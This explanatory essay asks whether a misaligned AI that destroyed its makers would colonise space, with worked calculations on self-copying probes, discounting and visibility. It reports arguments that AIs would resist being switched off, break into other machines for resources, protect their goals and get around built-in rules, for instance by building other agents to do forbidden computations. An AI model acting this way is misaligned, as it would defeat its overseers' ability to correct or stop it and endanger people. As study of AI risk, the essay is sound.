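# Whether misaligned AIs would expand into space

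## What the claim says and why it is made

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Writers who worry about such AIs mostly have in mind one powerful enough to act against its makers and succeed. Many of them think it would expand into space, taking control of matter and energy in other star systems, because more matter and energy help with almost any goal. They usually imagine it doing this with self-copying probes, which would fly to other stars, build copies of themselves from the material there and send the copies on. Whether misaligned AIs would expand matters for judging the danger from AI, and it also bears on an older puzzle in astronomy, which is why we see no sign of other civilizations.

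In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson turned that puzzle into an argument about the future. He listed nine stages on the way from dead matter to a civilization that fills the universe: a suitable star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, present-day humanity, and an "explosion" of colonization. Nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have got through all nine, so at least one stage must be far harder than it looks. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity may already have got past it by luck. If not, something stops civilizations like ours before they spread, and it will probably stop ours too.

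### AI as the filter, and the visibility objection

AI is an obvious candidate for a filter that lies ahead. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that artificial superintelligence arrives before a civilization can establish itself stably on more than one planet, and that a technical civilization therefore typically lasts less than 200 years. He used that lifetime in optimistic versions of the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations, and found the result consistent with searches having detected none so far.

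The problem with this explanation is that the AI remains after its makers are gone. Hanson had noted this in a parenthesis in a later post, writing that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly" was then the usual word for misaligned.) Gregory Lewis developed the remark into a full argument in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. An AI that kills its makers and spreads is itself expanding, lasting life in Hanson's sense, so the silent sky is evidence against it just as it is against biological colonists. This is the visibility objection. Lewis inferred that the more confident people are that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect expanding AI to lie ahead. He did not conclude that AI is safe, because a planet might have one chance in a googol of producing intelligent life, and that life might still fail nine times in ten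 to survive building superintelligence. One commenter on the post said Lewis's conclusion had always been the standard belief among people around the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the risk from AI.

One answer to the objection depends on the AIs' speed rather than their goals. Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that an AI expanding at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about a century behind its own light, so hardly any living observers would see it coming. The reply was that civilizations looking at an empty sky should then mostly arise early, before expanding AIs have taken the available planets, yet many stars with planets are billions of years older than the Sun. The speed argument therefore weakens the objection but makes humanity's late arrival odd.

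The other way around this problem is to deny that the AI spreads. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that many misaligned AIs are defective, for example because their goals contradict themselves or change each time the AI inspects them. Such an AI might grow powerful enough to destroy its civilization and then destroy itself. A commenter there noted that any explanation of this kind requires AIs to kill their makers and also refrain from spreading, nearly every time. That requirement is hard to meet, since a handful of exceptions among many thousands of AIs would be enough to fill the galaxy.

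A short exchange from August 2014, also on LessWrong, was about whether AIs would refrain from colonising space. *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard*, a four-sentence post, argues that AI could "easily" colonise the universe once it exists, so the filter must come before AI. If AI is easy, humanity may be about to build it, so either the filter is behind us or AI is hard. The first question in the comments was how likely an AI that could colonise the universe would be to decide to. The questioner thought the most common misaligned AIs would be weapons or failed attempts at a safe AI. Cautious builders limit a system's scope so that they can reason about it and contain the damage, and weapon-makers limit it for efficiency, so an accident would probably leave an AI with goals that concern one planet. One reply was that acquiring energy serves nearly any final goal, meaning anything an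 agent wants for its own sake, and that the search for energy does not end at the edge of a solar system. The questioner objected that energy from other stars would arrive far too late for an AI that works quickly on something at home. Others replied that an AI can always use more resources to become surer that it has done its task.

### Why almost any goal might lead to the stars

Hanson's argument from competition does not carry over to a single AI that has removed everyone able to oppose it. He argued that even if most of a civilization's descendants prefer to stay home, a few dissenters can fill an empty niche and soon outnumber them. He added that the society must be competitive enough for many of its members to hold and act on different views. Such an AI may contain no dissenters, so the case for its expansion has to rest on its goals.

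The claim comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, so most capable agents will pursue them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to get more, if necessary by breaking into other machines. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and added that an AI has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013)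 argues that agents have a reason to acquire resources early, because they can use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

He also reduced each drive to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The sentence for resources is a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and more resources help with playing better chess, then the agent should try to get more resources. Whether this reasoning extends to space depends on the second condition, which is easy to accept for a second computer but much harder for the ten-billionth star.

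In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the instrumental convergence thesis more carefully and extended it to space expansion. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so high intelligence alone does not lead an AI to kind or modest goals. Instrumental convergence holds that several means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but no drive to do so.

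Bostrom's argument for expansion has three steps. First, an AI with mature technology can turn raw matter and energy into whatever its goal calls for, such as computers, defences, backups or living things. Second, self-copying probes let the AI reach distant matter using few resources, because it has to build only one successful probe and the copies do the rest. Third, when something takes so few resources to get, it is worth having even if it adds very little. Bostrom concluded that an extremely wide range of goals would lead a superintelligence without rivals to send probes in every direction, in a sphere growing at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. He made exceptions for agents without the technology and for agents facing competitors of similar power, and said that the strategic considerations for an AI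 unsure whether such competitors exist were not well understood.

More recent statements vary in how much they claim. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence. One of its pages, *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, describes matter and energy as useful for "almost every goal". Another, *Instrumental Convergence*, makes a narrower claim about open-ended preferences that no amount of resources can satisfy. The narrower claim is close to a truism, but the broader one needs a separate argument that few goals can be satisfied.

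### From useful to extreme, and from Earth to the stars

David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of the wider case for AI catastrophe, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence conflates two claims. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals (Goal Realization). The second is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those means (Goal Pursuit). The second is harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers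 humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this claim.

The claim about space needs one step more than Thorstad's three. Laid out in order, with the last one added, the steps are:

1. Distant matter and energy, like other resources, would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of capable agents would therefore pursue resources.
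3. Many of them would do so to an extreme degree, at the cost of their makers.
4. Those agents would carry the pursuit on to other stars.

The visibility objection is a reply to people who blame AI for the silence, and they already assume the third step, that the AI destroyed its makers. The fourth step still needs an argument. An AI ruthless enough to kill a whole species is unlikely to have moral qualms about dismantling an uninhabited star, but it would also need a reason to do so, and its reasons for acting on Earth may not apply elsewhere. Bostrom notes that humans might be a threat to an AI as well as a source of raw material, and that threat ends once they are dead. Earth's resources are also close at hand, whereas the nearest other star is more than four light-years away. An AI with a small, quick task could kill everyone to prevent interference, finish the task and have no further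 use for anything.

### The gain-versus-cost test

What decides the fourth step is a comparison. An agent expands if the expected gain to its goal exceeds what expansion costs and risks, and that same goal sets the value of all three. In symbols, the AI expands if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *R*

Here *G* is how much the AI would gain, as measured by its goal, from having the distant resources, and *p* is the probability that expansion delivers them. *C* is how much it would lose, by the same measure, by spending material and effort on probes. *R* is the expected loss from dangers that expansion creates, such as a hostile civilization noticing the probes, or distant copies of the AI drifting away from the original goal and coming back as rivals.

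To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI expects to reach 0.999 of the best possible result using only its home system. Distant resources can then add at most 0.001, and with even odds of success the expected gain is 0.0005. If building the probes lowers the result by 0.000001, the AI should launch them, because the expected gain is five hundred times larger. But if expansion also carries a one in a thousand chance of losing everything, *R* is about 0.001, twice the expected gain, and the AI should stay at home. Bostrom's point that probes take few resources implies that *C* is close to zero, but it doesn't reduce *R*, and it gives the AI no reason to expand when *G* is zero.

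Bostrom listed reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology, and most of them fit into the inequality. It may foresee no use for it (*G* is zero). The cost may be too large for the benefit, for instance because the AI heavily discounts the future. Its final goal may require it to abstain, which makes *G* negative. It may fear that the technology would threaten its own stability, which belongs under *R*. He also mentions an earlier binding commitment, which the AI would keep even after it became inconvenient.

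The test assumes an agent that weighs outcomes against a goal in a consistent way. Omohundro thought advanced AIs would tend towards this, since an agent with circular preferences wastes its resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. Bostrom was less sure that the pressure towards consistency is strong, because an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never meets anyone who tries to exploit it. So an AI could fail to expand even though the test favours expansion, because it does not weigh outcomes consistently.

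Whether a particular AI would expand into space depends first on whether anything in its goal depends on what distant resources provide, and then on whether the gain outweighs the resources spent and the risk. It also depends on reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own goals, including through changes to itself or its successors. Omohundro expected AIs to protect their goals and to treat barriers as problems to solve. In his example, an AI designed to recoil from altering its own code builds other agents to do the altered computations. An AI might similarly get around a rule against leaving the solar system if the rule only obstructed its goal, but it would have reason to defend the rule if it were part of the goal. Bostrom acknowledges that agents sometimes change their final goals on purpose, for example to make a promise credible to others. The remaining question is whether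 distant astronomers would notice the expansion.

An AI that has destroyed its makers could then do one of three things. It may stay at home, leaving a dead or altered planet and a silent sky, as the proposal that AI is the filter requires. It may expand quietly, without changing stars or galaxies enough for anyone far away to notice. Hanson conceded that small colonies in the asteroid belt could be hard to detect, and that colonists would go unseen if the structures that suited them best looked natural, though he thought it unlikely that they always would. Or it may expand visibly, as the visibility objection assumes. According to Hanson, even a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would alter its spectrum, and a swarm of solar collectors would alter its brightness. He thought advanced colonists might take stars apart, or enclose them in shells to capture their light, well within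 a million years of arriving, and that people on Earth would know by now if anyone had done much of this to nearby stars.

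## An AI that wants as much as possible of something

The claim that a misaligned AI would expand is strongest when the AI's goal has no upper limit. The usual example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, which Bostrom introduced in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal, so that it wants above all to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example uses paperclips partly because nobody expects an AI to have exactly this goal, and partly because paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars.

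Like Omohundro, Bostrom expected such an AI to protect its goal, because if it turned itself into something that cared about poetry, there would be fewer paperclips. He added that this reasoning need not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom stated the goal as the total number of paperclips in the AI's "future lightcone", meaning every place and time it could still affect. A paperclip made in another galaxy ten billion years from now therefore counts as much as one made on Earth today. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts the number of stars that probes from Earth could reach at about 4 × 10²⁰, so nearly everything this AI could ever have is outside its home system. Under the gain-versus-cost test, the gain is so large that the other terms hardly matter. Even if the AI had to risk its whole home system on a launch with a one-in-a-million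 chance of success, it should still launch, because the expected gain would be a millionth of those stars, or 400 trillion.

### What it would take to reach every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that can still be reached. They imagined humanity doing this, but conceded that a real society is unlikely to devote itself so completely to one project. A paperclip maximiser would do so by definition, so their figures apply better to it than to humanity. They allowed any technology consistent with known physical laws, even if nobody has built it, and assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and automate any task they can perform.

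They began with the payload, the part that has to arrive and copy itself. A one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns, so they thought 30 grams was a reasonable mass for a self-copying machine, including its AI and manipulator arms. All the data the machine needs would weigh a few grams at most if stored at the density of DNA. Their upper bound was 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself.

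The payload also has to stop when it gets there. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that it brakes with a rocket that carries its own fuel, so the mass required rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket that stops 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes at launch. To stop the same payload from 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would have to weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore paired each type of engine with a speed from which it could stop the payload. Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, would accelerate the probes with 50 per cent efficiency.

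That energy comes from the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors that beam power back for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that each load of material takes five years to become working collectors, that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors around the Sun.

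The table gives their results. The launch times assume that the whole swarm powers the launch and does nothing else.

| How the probe brakes | Launch mass (30 g payload) | Speed (share of light speed) | Bright galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
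| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies. The six hours in the title are the time needed to collect the energy for the fusion probes. Each carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so 1.52 billion of them carry 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, and a sixth of that reaches the probes after losses in the swarm and the launchers. At that rate, collecting the energy takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours. This leaves out the time needed to build the launchers and the probes, and the flights last billions of years.

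A single heavy probe gives a simpler check, which does not depend on most of these assumptions. Suppose a probe of 1,000 tonnes travels at half the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

*E* = (γ − 1) *m* *c*²

where *m* is its mass, *c* is the speed of light, and γ is a factor from relativity that equals about 1.155 at this speed. With *m* at 10⁶ kilograms and *c*² at 9 × 10¹⁶, the energy is about 1.4 × 10²² joules. The Sun's yearly output is about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules, so the probe needs roughly one part in 10¹² of it. That is less than a day of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. If the probe braked with the fusion rocket above, about one and a half tonnes would arrive, fifty thousand times the 30 grams that Armstrong and Sandberg thought sufficient. An AI confined to one planet could pay for this launch without taking Mercury apart.

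### How far the numbers can be trusted

Armstrong and Sandberg named rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest parts of their design. They assumed that a fission rocket could use 90 per cent of the energy that fission releases, whereas reactor designs of the time could reach a little over half. At 50 per cent, their equations give a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31, and two days of energy collection instead of half an hour. These increases would make no difference to an AI planning for billions of years.

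Dust is a bigger problem, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust in the way. They assumed that a probe could survive a collision as violent as a grenade blast, which is how hard a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Using a model of how common such grains are, they estimated that about 31 probes must leave for one to reach the farthest galaxies, and rounded this up to 40. With ten times as much large dust, the same formula gives some 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They concluded that travel beyond the Local Group, the small cluster that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, would then be problematic.

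Slower probes meet fewer dangerous grains, but the figure of two probes per galaxy looks optimistic. The dust calculation uses a cross-section of one square centimetre, on the grounds that a probe could fold itself up tightly while coasting. That is plausible for a five-kilogram probe, but a 35-tonne fission probe of the same width would be about 18 kilometres long, even if it were solid uranium. The problem is not fatal, because a heavy probe could carry shielding, which the calculation leaves out.

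*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) describes the earlier model as an existence proof, meant to show that colonization on this scale is physically possible. These doubts don't weaken it much for that purpose. The argument that a paperclip maximiser would expand into space also doesn't depend on the whole model. If dust made other galaxies unreachable, the Milky Way would still offer about 250 billion stars, and shorter flights at lower speeds avoid most of the difficulties. The case for expansion is therefore much stronger for other stars than for other galaxies.

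### The cost of waiting

Even an AI that does not care when it gets its paperclips has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Physicist S. Jay Olson puts the present limit at about 16.7 billion light-years for something leaving now at nearly the speed of light. (This is the distance as it stands today, leaving out later expansion.) A probe that leaves a year later falls a light-year short of that limit. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, each year of delay loses about one part in 5.6 billion of everything in reach. By Arbital's count of stars, that is some 70 billion stars a year, or more than 2,000 every second.

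Stars also burn while the AI waits, but the Sun turns less than one part in 10¹³ of its mass into light each year. For an AI that wants matter, the loss of distant galaxies is therefore thousands of times more important.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the corresponding calculation for human lives. He estimated that if advanced computers could simulate people, each second's delay in colonizing our local supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk of never colonizing by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument holds only if value adds up across people and does not shrink with time. A paperclip maximiser values paperclips in this way.

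By the same reasoning, the AI should take its time over preparations that raise its chance of success. At the rate above, a delay of ten million years would put less than 0.2 per cent of the reachable stars out of reach. Better engines can also justify a delay. Sandberg calculated that over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. So the AI might spend centuries or even millennia on testing before its main launch, but it has no reason to wait forever. A pause of a million years would make no noticeable difference to an astronomer in another galaxy.

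### Whether wanting paperclips slows it down

A maximiser might still lose out to something that wants only to spread. An AI that turns part of each star system into paperclips has less left for launching probes, and competitors that make none might overtake it. Hanson has argued that colonists moving in short hops would face pressure to use up more and more of what they find to keep moving.

The limited size of the reachable universe weakens this worry. If space were endless and full of resources, the slightest handicap would eventually be decisive, because faster colonists would surround slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But probes from here can go only some billions of light-years. A probe must already carry an AI, star maps and a library of technology, and the instruction to make paperclips later adds almost nothing to this load. If it slowed the probe by one part in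 a trillion, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, far less than the random differences from uneven distances between stars or accidents on the way. The one part in a trillion is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were many times higher.

The AI can also delay making paperclips. It can use the resources it finds to expand faster while there are unclaimed galaxies ahead, and build its factories once the frontier has moved on. Biological colonists might not stick to such a plan for billions of years, but an AI could write it into its probes and protect it with error-correcting codes. For most of the journey, then, a paperclip maximiser would behave just like an AI that wanted only to spread.

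A probe can make up for a much lower launch speed by stopping to relaunch. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can reach about 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). Sandberg reports that if it stops every billion years to build a new launcher and regain its speed, it reaches 2.31 billion parsecs, almost exactly as far as a probe launched once at 80 per cent of the speed of light.

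### How visible it would be

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) connects AI accidents to what astronomers might see. Olson takes instrumental convergence from Omohundro and Bostrom without testing it, and argues that expansion therefore does not depend on what the aliens are like. Even if advanced species tend to be monks with no interest in worldly gain, some of them may build a superintelligence carelessly, and such accidents are "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe". However, the generic superintelligence he describes has the sole goal of maximising some quantity, so he shows how large such an accident could become but leaves open how often they would happen.

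Olson modelled the expansion as a sphere growing at constant speed and checked this simplification against simulated galaxy positions. In a region containing 44,215 galaxies, probes that travelled from galaxy to galaxy in hops of at most 60 million light-years covered on average only 1.1 per cent more distance than a straight line. The uneven spacing of galaxies would therefore barely slow the expansion, and a maximiser's territory would look like a steadily growing sphere.

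The point about speed made in reply to Lewis also applies between galaxies, so the ball could be hard to see. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, an observer a billion light-years away would have a billion years to notice a frontier moving at half the speed of light, but only ten million years at 99 per cent. Olson therefore expected present surveys to find nothing if very fast expansion is easy, even if advanced life has already transformed a substantial fraction of the universe.

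A telescope survey that finds no sign of fast maximisers is weak evidence against them, but the fact that nobody has dismantled the Earth is stronger evidence. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies probes could have reached us from by now. There are about 2.6 million if the probes set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of it. A paperclip maximiser that arose early enough in any of these galaxies, and aimed for everything in reach, would have arrived already. For this kind of AI, the visibility objection therefore applies to many millions of galaxies besides our own.

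Armstrong and Sandberg also noted that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly, since probes are tiny and one Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy would probably escape notice. But a paperclip maximiser without rivals gains nothing from discretion, and it wastes raw material with every star it leaves shining.

An AI that wants to compute as many decimals of pi as possible might seize matter early and leave it cold and idle. In the discussion of Bostrom's *How big is the cosmic endowment* (2014), a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that waiting for the universe to cool could multiply the computation available by 10³⁰. The AI would probably still want to put out the stars before waiting, and astronomers could notice them disappearing.

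### What the case takes for granted

The paperclip maximiser expands because it and its situation meet several conditions at once. Each later case removes one of these conditions.

1. Value is proportional to resources. Twice as much matter makes twice as many paperclips, so the ten-billionth star is worth as much to the AI as the first.
2. The AI is indifferent to when and where it gets what it wants. If it cared only about the next thousand years, or about paperclips on Earth, a galaxy a billion light-years away would have little or no value in itself.
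3. No dangerous rivals are waiting. The AI assumes that launching probes will not provoke anyone able to destroy it.
4. The probes stay loyal. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan helps here, because each probe flies straight to its target and at most two rounds of copying separate the farthest colonies from home. A spread by short hops involves many more generations, and so more chances for the goal to change.
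5. The AI is confident that the world around it is real. Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence may think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. In that case the distant stars may not exist as places where it could make anything, and its best plan would depend on its guess about who is running the simulation and why.

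## An AI that discounts the future

A paperclip maximiser doesn't care when it gets its paperclips, but another AI might value a benefit less the later it comes. Even at the speed of light, reaching the nearest star would take more than four years, so an AI that discounted the future steeply enough would have no reason to go there. However, the discount rate would have to be surprisingly high.

Economists describe impatience with discounted utility theory, which Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey developed in the early twentieth century. It multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight that shrinks with delay. As *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* explains, Samuelson let the weight shrink at a constant rate for the sake of simplicity. This is exponential discounting. A benefit *B* that arrives after *t* years is worth

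*B* × e^(−*rt*)

today, where *r* is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, value halves about every 14 years, and a benefit a century away is worth less than one per cent of the same benefit now. The halving time is always 0.69 divided by *r*, and it is usually the easier number to picture.

### The argument that impatient agents stay at home

PhilGoetz (2011) argued in the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future* that any agent that discounts the future exponentially can ignore space. Suppose the agent has the best technology that physics allows, so it can gain more only by acquiring more resources. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of stars it holds can grow no faster than *t*² in a flat disc like the Milky Way, or *t*³ in a ball. The discount weight shrinks exponentially, which in the long run outweighs this growth.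 Doubling the time multiplies the stars in a disc by four, but it turns a weight of one thousandth into one millionth. One commenter remarked that this would explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

In the post's worked example, a civilization spreads at the speed of light from the crowded centre of the galaxy and holds about 120*t*² stars after *t* years. Each star yields one unit of value a year, and a unit's present value halves for every ten years of delay, because investments roughly double money in that time. PhilGoetz put the total value of the future at 6,006 units, of which 5,805 came in the first ten years and the remaining 3.3 per cent came later.

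The example gets this the wrong way round. If *a* is the discount rate, here 0.0693 a year, the share of all value that arrives in the first *T* years is

1 − e^(−*aT*) × (1 + *aT* + (*aT*)²/2)

For ten years this gives 3.3 per cent, or about 200 of the 6,006 units. The other 5,805 units, about 97 per cent of the value, come after year ten. Both of the post's figures leave out the factor of 120, which does not affect the shares. A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, found the mistake at the time, using several programs to get 24,008 units out of 720,667 for the first ten years. PhilGoetz was not persuaded, because it seemed that with a halving time of ten years, half the value should come by year ten. But the number of stars quadruples between year 10 and year 20 while the weight only halves, so year 20 contributes twice as much as year 10. Half the total has arrived by about year 39 and 99 per cent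 by about year 121.

The post also considers minds that run 100 times faster and discount the future according to the time they experience. For them, value halves about every five weeks of calendar time. The post's calculation is right in this case, and the value of everything after the first ten years is about two parts in 10²⁷ of the total.

The argument also depends on physics as we know it. At Carl Shulman's suggestion, PhilGoetz added an exception for any loophole that allows exponential growth, such as by creating new universes. If such growth outpaced the discount rate, the far future would matter most, and even a very impatient AI would have reason to look for a loophole.

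The more serious problem is that these shares don't determine whether the AI should leave home. A commenter asked whether an agent with the same preferences would be better off if it expanded anyway. PhilGoetz answered that expanding means giving up something else, which is true, but the AI gives up very little. The decision depends on how the discounted value of new stars compares with the value of the resources needed to reach them. If a probe takes almost no resources, it doesn't matter that most of the value falls in the first century.

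### What other stars are worth to an impatient AI

Suppose that the home star yields one unit of value a year, forever. At discount rate *r*, this is worth 1/*r* today. Now let the AI spread in all directions at speed *v* through a region with *n* stars per cubic light-year, each of which yields one unit a year from the moment of arrival. After *t* years it holds (4/3)π*nv*³*t*³ stars. Weighting each year's yield by e^(−*rt*) and adding up over all time gives 8π*nv*³/*r*⁴. Dividing by the value of the home star gives

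off-world value ÷ home value = 8π*nv*³ / *r*³

Near the Sun there are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. Even with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an AI expanding at half the speed of light would still expect about 100 times as much value from other stars as from its own. The ratio is the same if the AI uses up each star in one burst on arrival, because both values then lose the same factor of 1/*r*.

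Since the ratio falls with the cube of the discount rate, it is only about 13 at 10 per cent a year. The formula also treats stars as if they were spread evenly through space like a gas, so it fails for an AI that cares only about the next few years, when no star is close enough to reach in that time. For such an AI, we have to consider the nearest star by itself.

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.25 light-years away, or 8.5 years at half the speed of light. The launch energy worked out for a 1,000-tonne probe was about one part in 10¹² of the Sun's yearly output, so the AI should launch if

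e^(−8.5*r*) / *r* > 10⁻¹²

This fails only if the discount rate *r* is above about 3.1 per year, which means that a unit's value to the AI halves with every 81 days of delay, or faster. An AI that impatient would take one unit today over twenty units a year from now.

The resources spent on the probe hardly affect this threshold, because they enter the calculation only as a logarithm. If the probe took a million times more resources, or had one chance in a million of arriving, the AI would still launch it unless value halved in a little over five months. Delay matters much more. The calculation assumes that the new star yields its full output as soon as the probe lands, but a real probe would have to build collectors first. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, for example, turning Mercury into a swarm of collectors takes 31 years. The table shows how the threshold changes.

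| Time between launch and the star's full output | AI stays home if value halves at least this fast |
|---|---|
| 8.5 years (flight only) | every 81 days |
| 39.5 years (flight and 31 years of building) | every year |
| 108.5 years (flight and a century of building) | every 2.6 years |
| 1,008.5 years (flight and a millennium of building) | every 22 years |

The table leaves out the time needed to design the probe and build a launcher, as well as other uses for the energy. While its industry is still growing quickly, an impatient AI would rather put all available energy into that growth. This gives it a reason to delay launching until the home system is full, but not to stay there forever.

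### One star at a time

The post overlooks that, under exponential discounting, moving every date a year later multiplies all the values by the same factor, so it never changes which option is best. A copy of the AI that has settled the nearest star therefore faces much the same choice about the next star as the original AI faced about the first, and it and every later copy decide the same way.

If an AI valued a reward half as much for every ten years of delay, it would accept a wait of up to about 437 years between spending resources on a probe and getting the full output of one star. After 31 years of building, that leaves time for a flight of 200 light-years at half the speed of light. Stars in our part of the galaxy are only a few light-years apart, so the copies would not run out of targets. If each hop covered five light-years and took 41 years including the building, they would cross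 the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way in less than a million years. The far side of the galaxy is too distant to be worth anything to the original AI, but the expansion only requires each AI in the chain to want the next star.

Probes travelling between galaxies usually have no stars to stop at on the way. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. An AI whose probes travel at half the speed of light would send them there only if its halving time were longer than about 50,000 years, even if it gained the yield of a trillion stars as soon as the probes arrived. An AI that discounts the future at anything like a human rate would fill its own galaxy and stop there, unless stray stars between galaxies are close enough together for probes to travel from one to the next.

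This weakens the visibility objection but doesn't remove it. Probes from paperclip maximisers in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, but we would meet an impatient AI only if it had arisen in or very near the Milky Way, and quite possibly our galaxy has never produced one. Astronomers might still notice other galaxies that such AIs had filled. Impatience would make these AIs easier to see, because an AI that wants results soon would put each star to use at once.

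### Other kinds of impatience

People seem to discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that they give a benefit *t* days away the weight 1/(1 + *kt*). A standard way to estimate *k* is the Kirby questionnaire, which asks for 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Taking $54 today over $55 in 117 days requires almost no impatience. Someone who takes $11 today over $30 in a week discounts steeply, with a *k* of about 0.25 per day or more.

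Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly. With a *k* of 0.25 a day, a star 8.5 years away keeps about 1/770 of its value, which is still more than a billion times the cost of the probe. An exponential rate of 0.25 a day would leave less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. An AI that discounts hyperbolically could therefore be very impatient about next week and still launch probes.

An AI's preferences could also change as time passes. A person might prefer $30 in 37 days to $11 in 30 days, but once the 30 days are up, take the $11 rather than wait another week for the $30. An AI that discounts the future this way might plan a great project and put it off forever. But if a probe takes few resources to launch, delaying it saves almost nothing, so this would matter only for projects that take a lot of resources.

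PhilGoetz considered all non-exponential discounting irrational for this reason, and cited Yudkowsky's *Against discount rates* (2008) for the proof. Steve Rayhawk replied in the comments that the proof covers only agents that always measure delay from the present moment. An agent that attaches its weights to calendar dates can use any weights without ever reversing a preference.

The simplest example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by a fixed date and cares about nothing after it. If fewer than 8.5 years remain, a probe travelling at half the speed of light cannot reach the nearest star in time, so the AI will not send one. If a thousand years remain, its probes can travel 500 light-years, a range that would include about two million stars at the density near the Sun. After the date passes, the AI has no reason to continue, but whatever it has built would remain for astronomers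 to find. If an AI instead always cares about the next century, its deadline would keep moving, so each new colony would have a reason to launch more probes.

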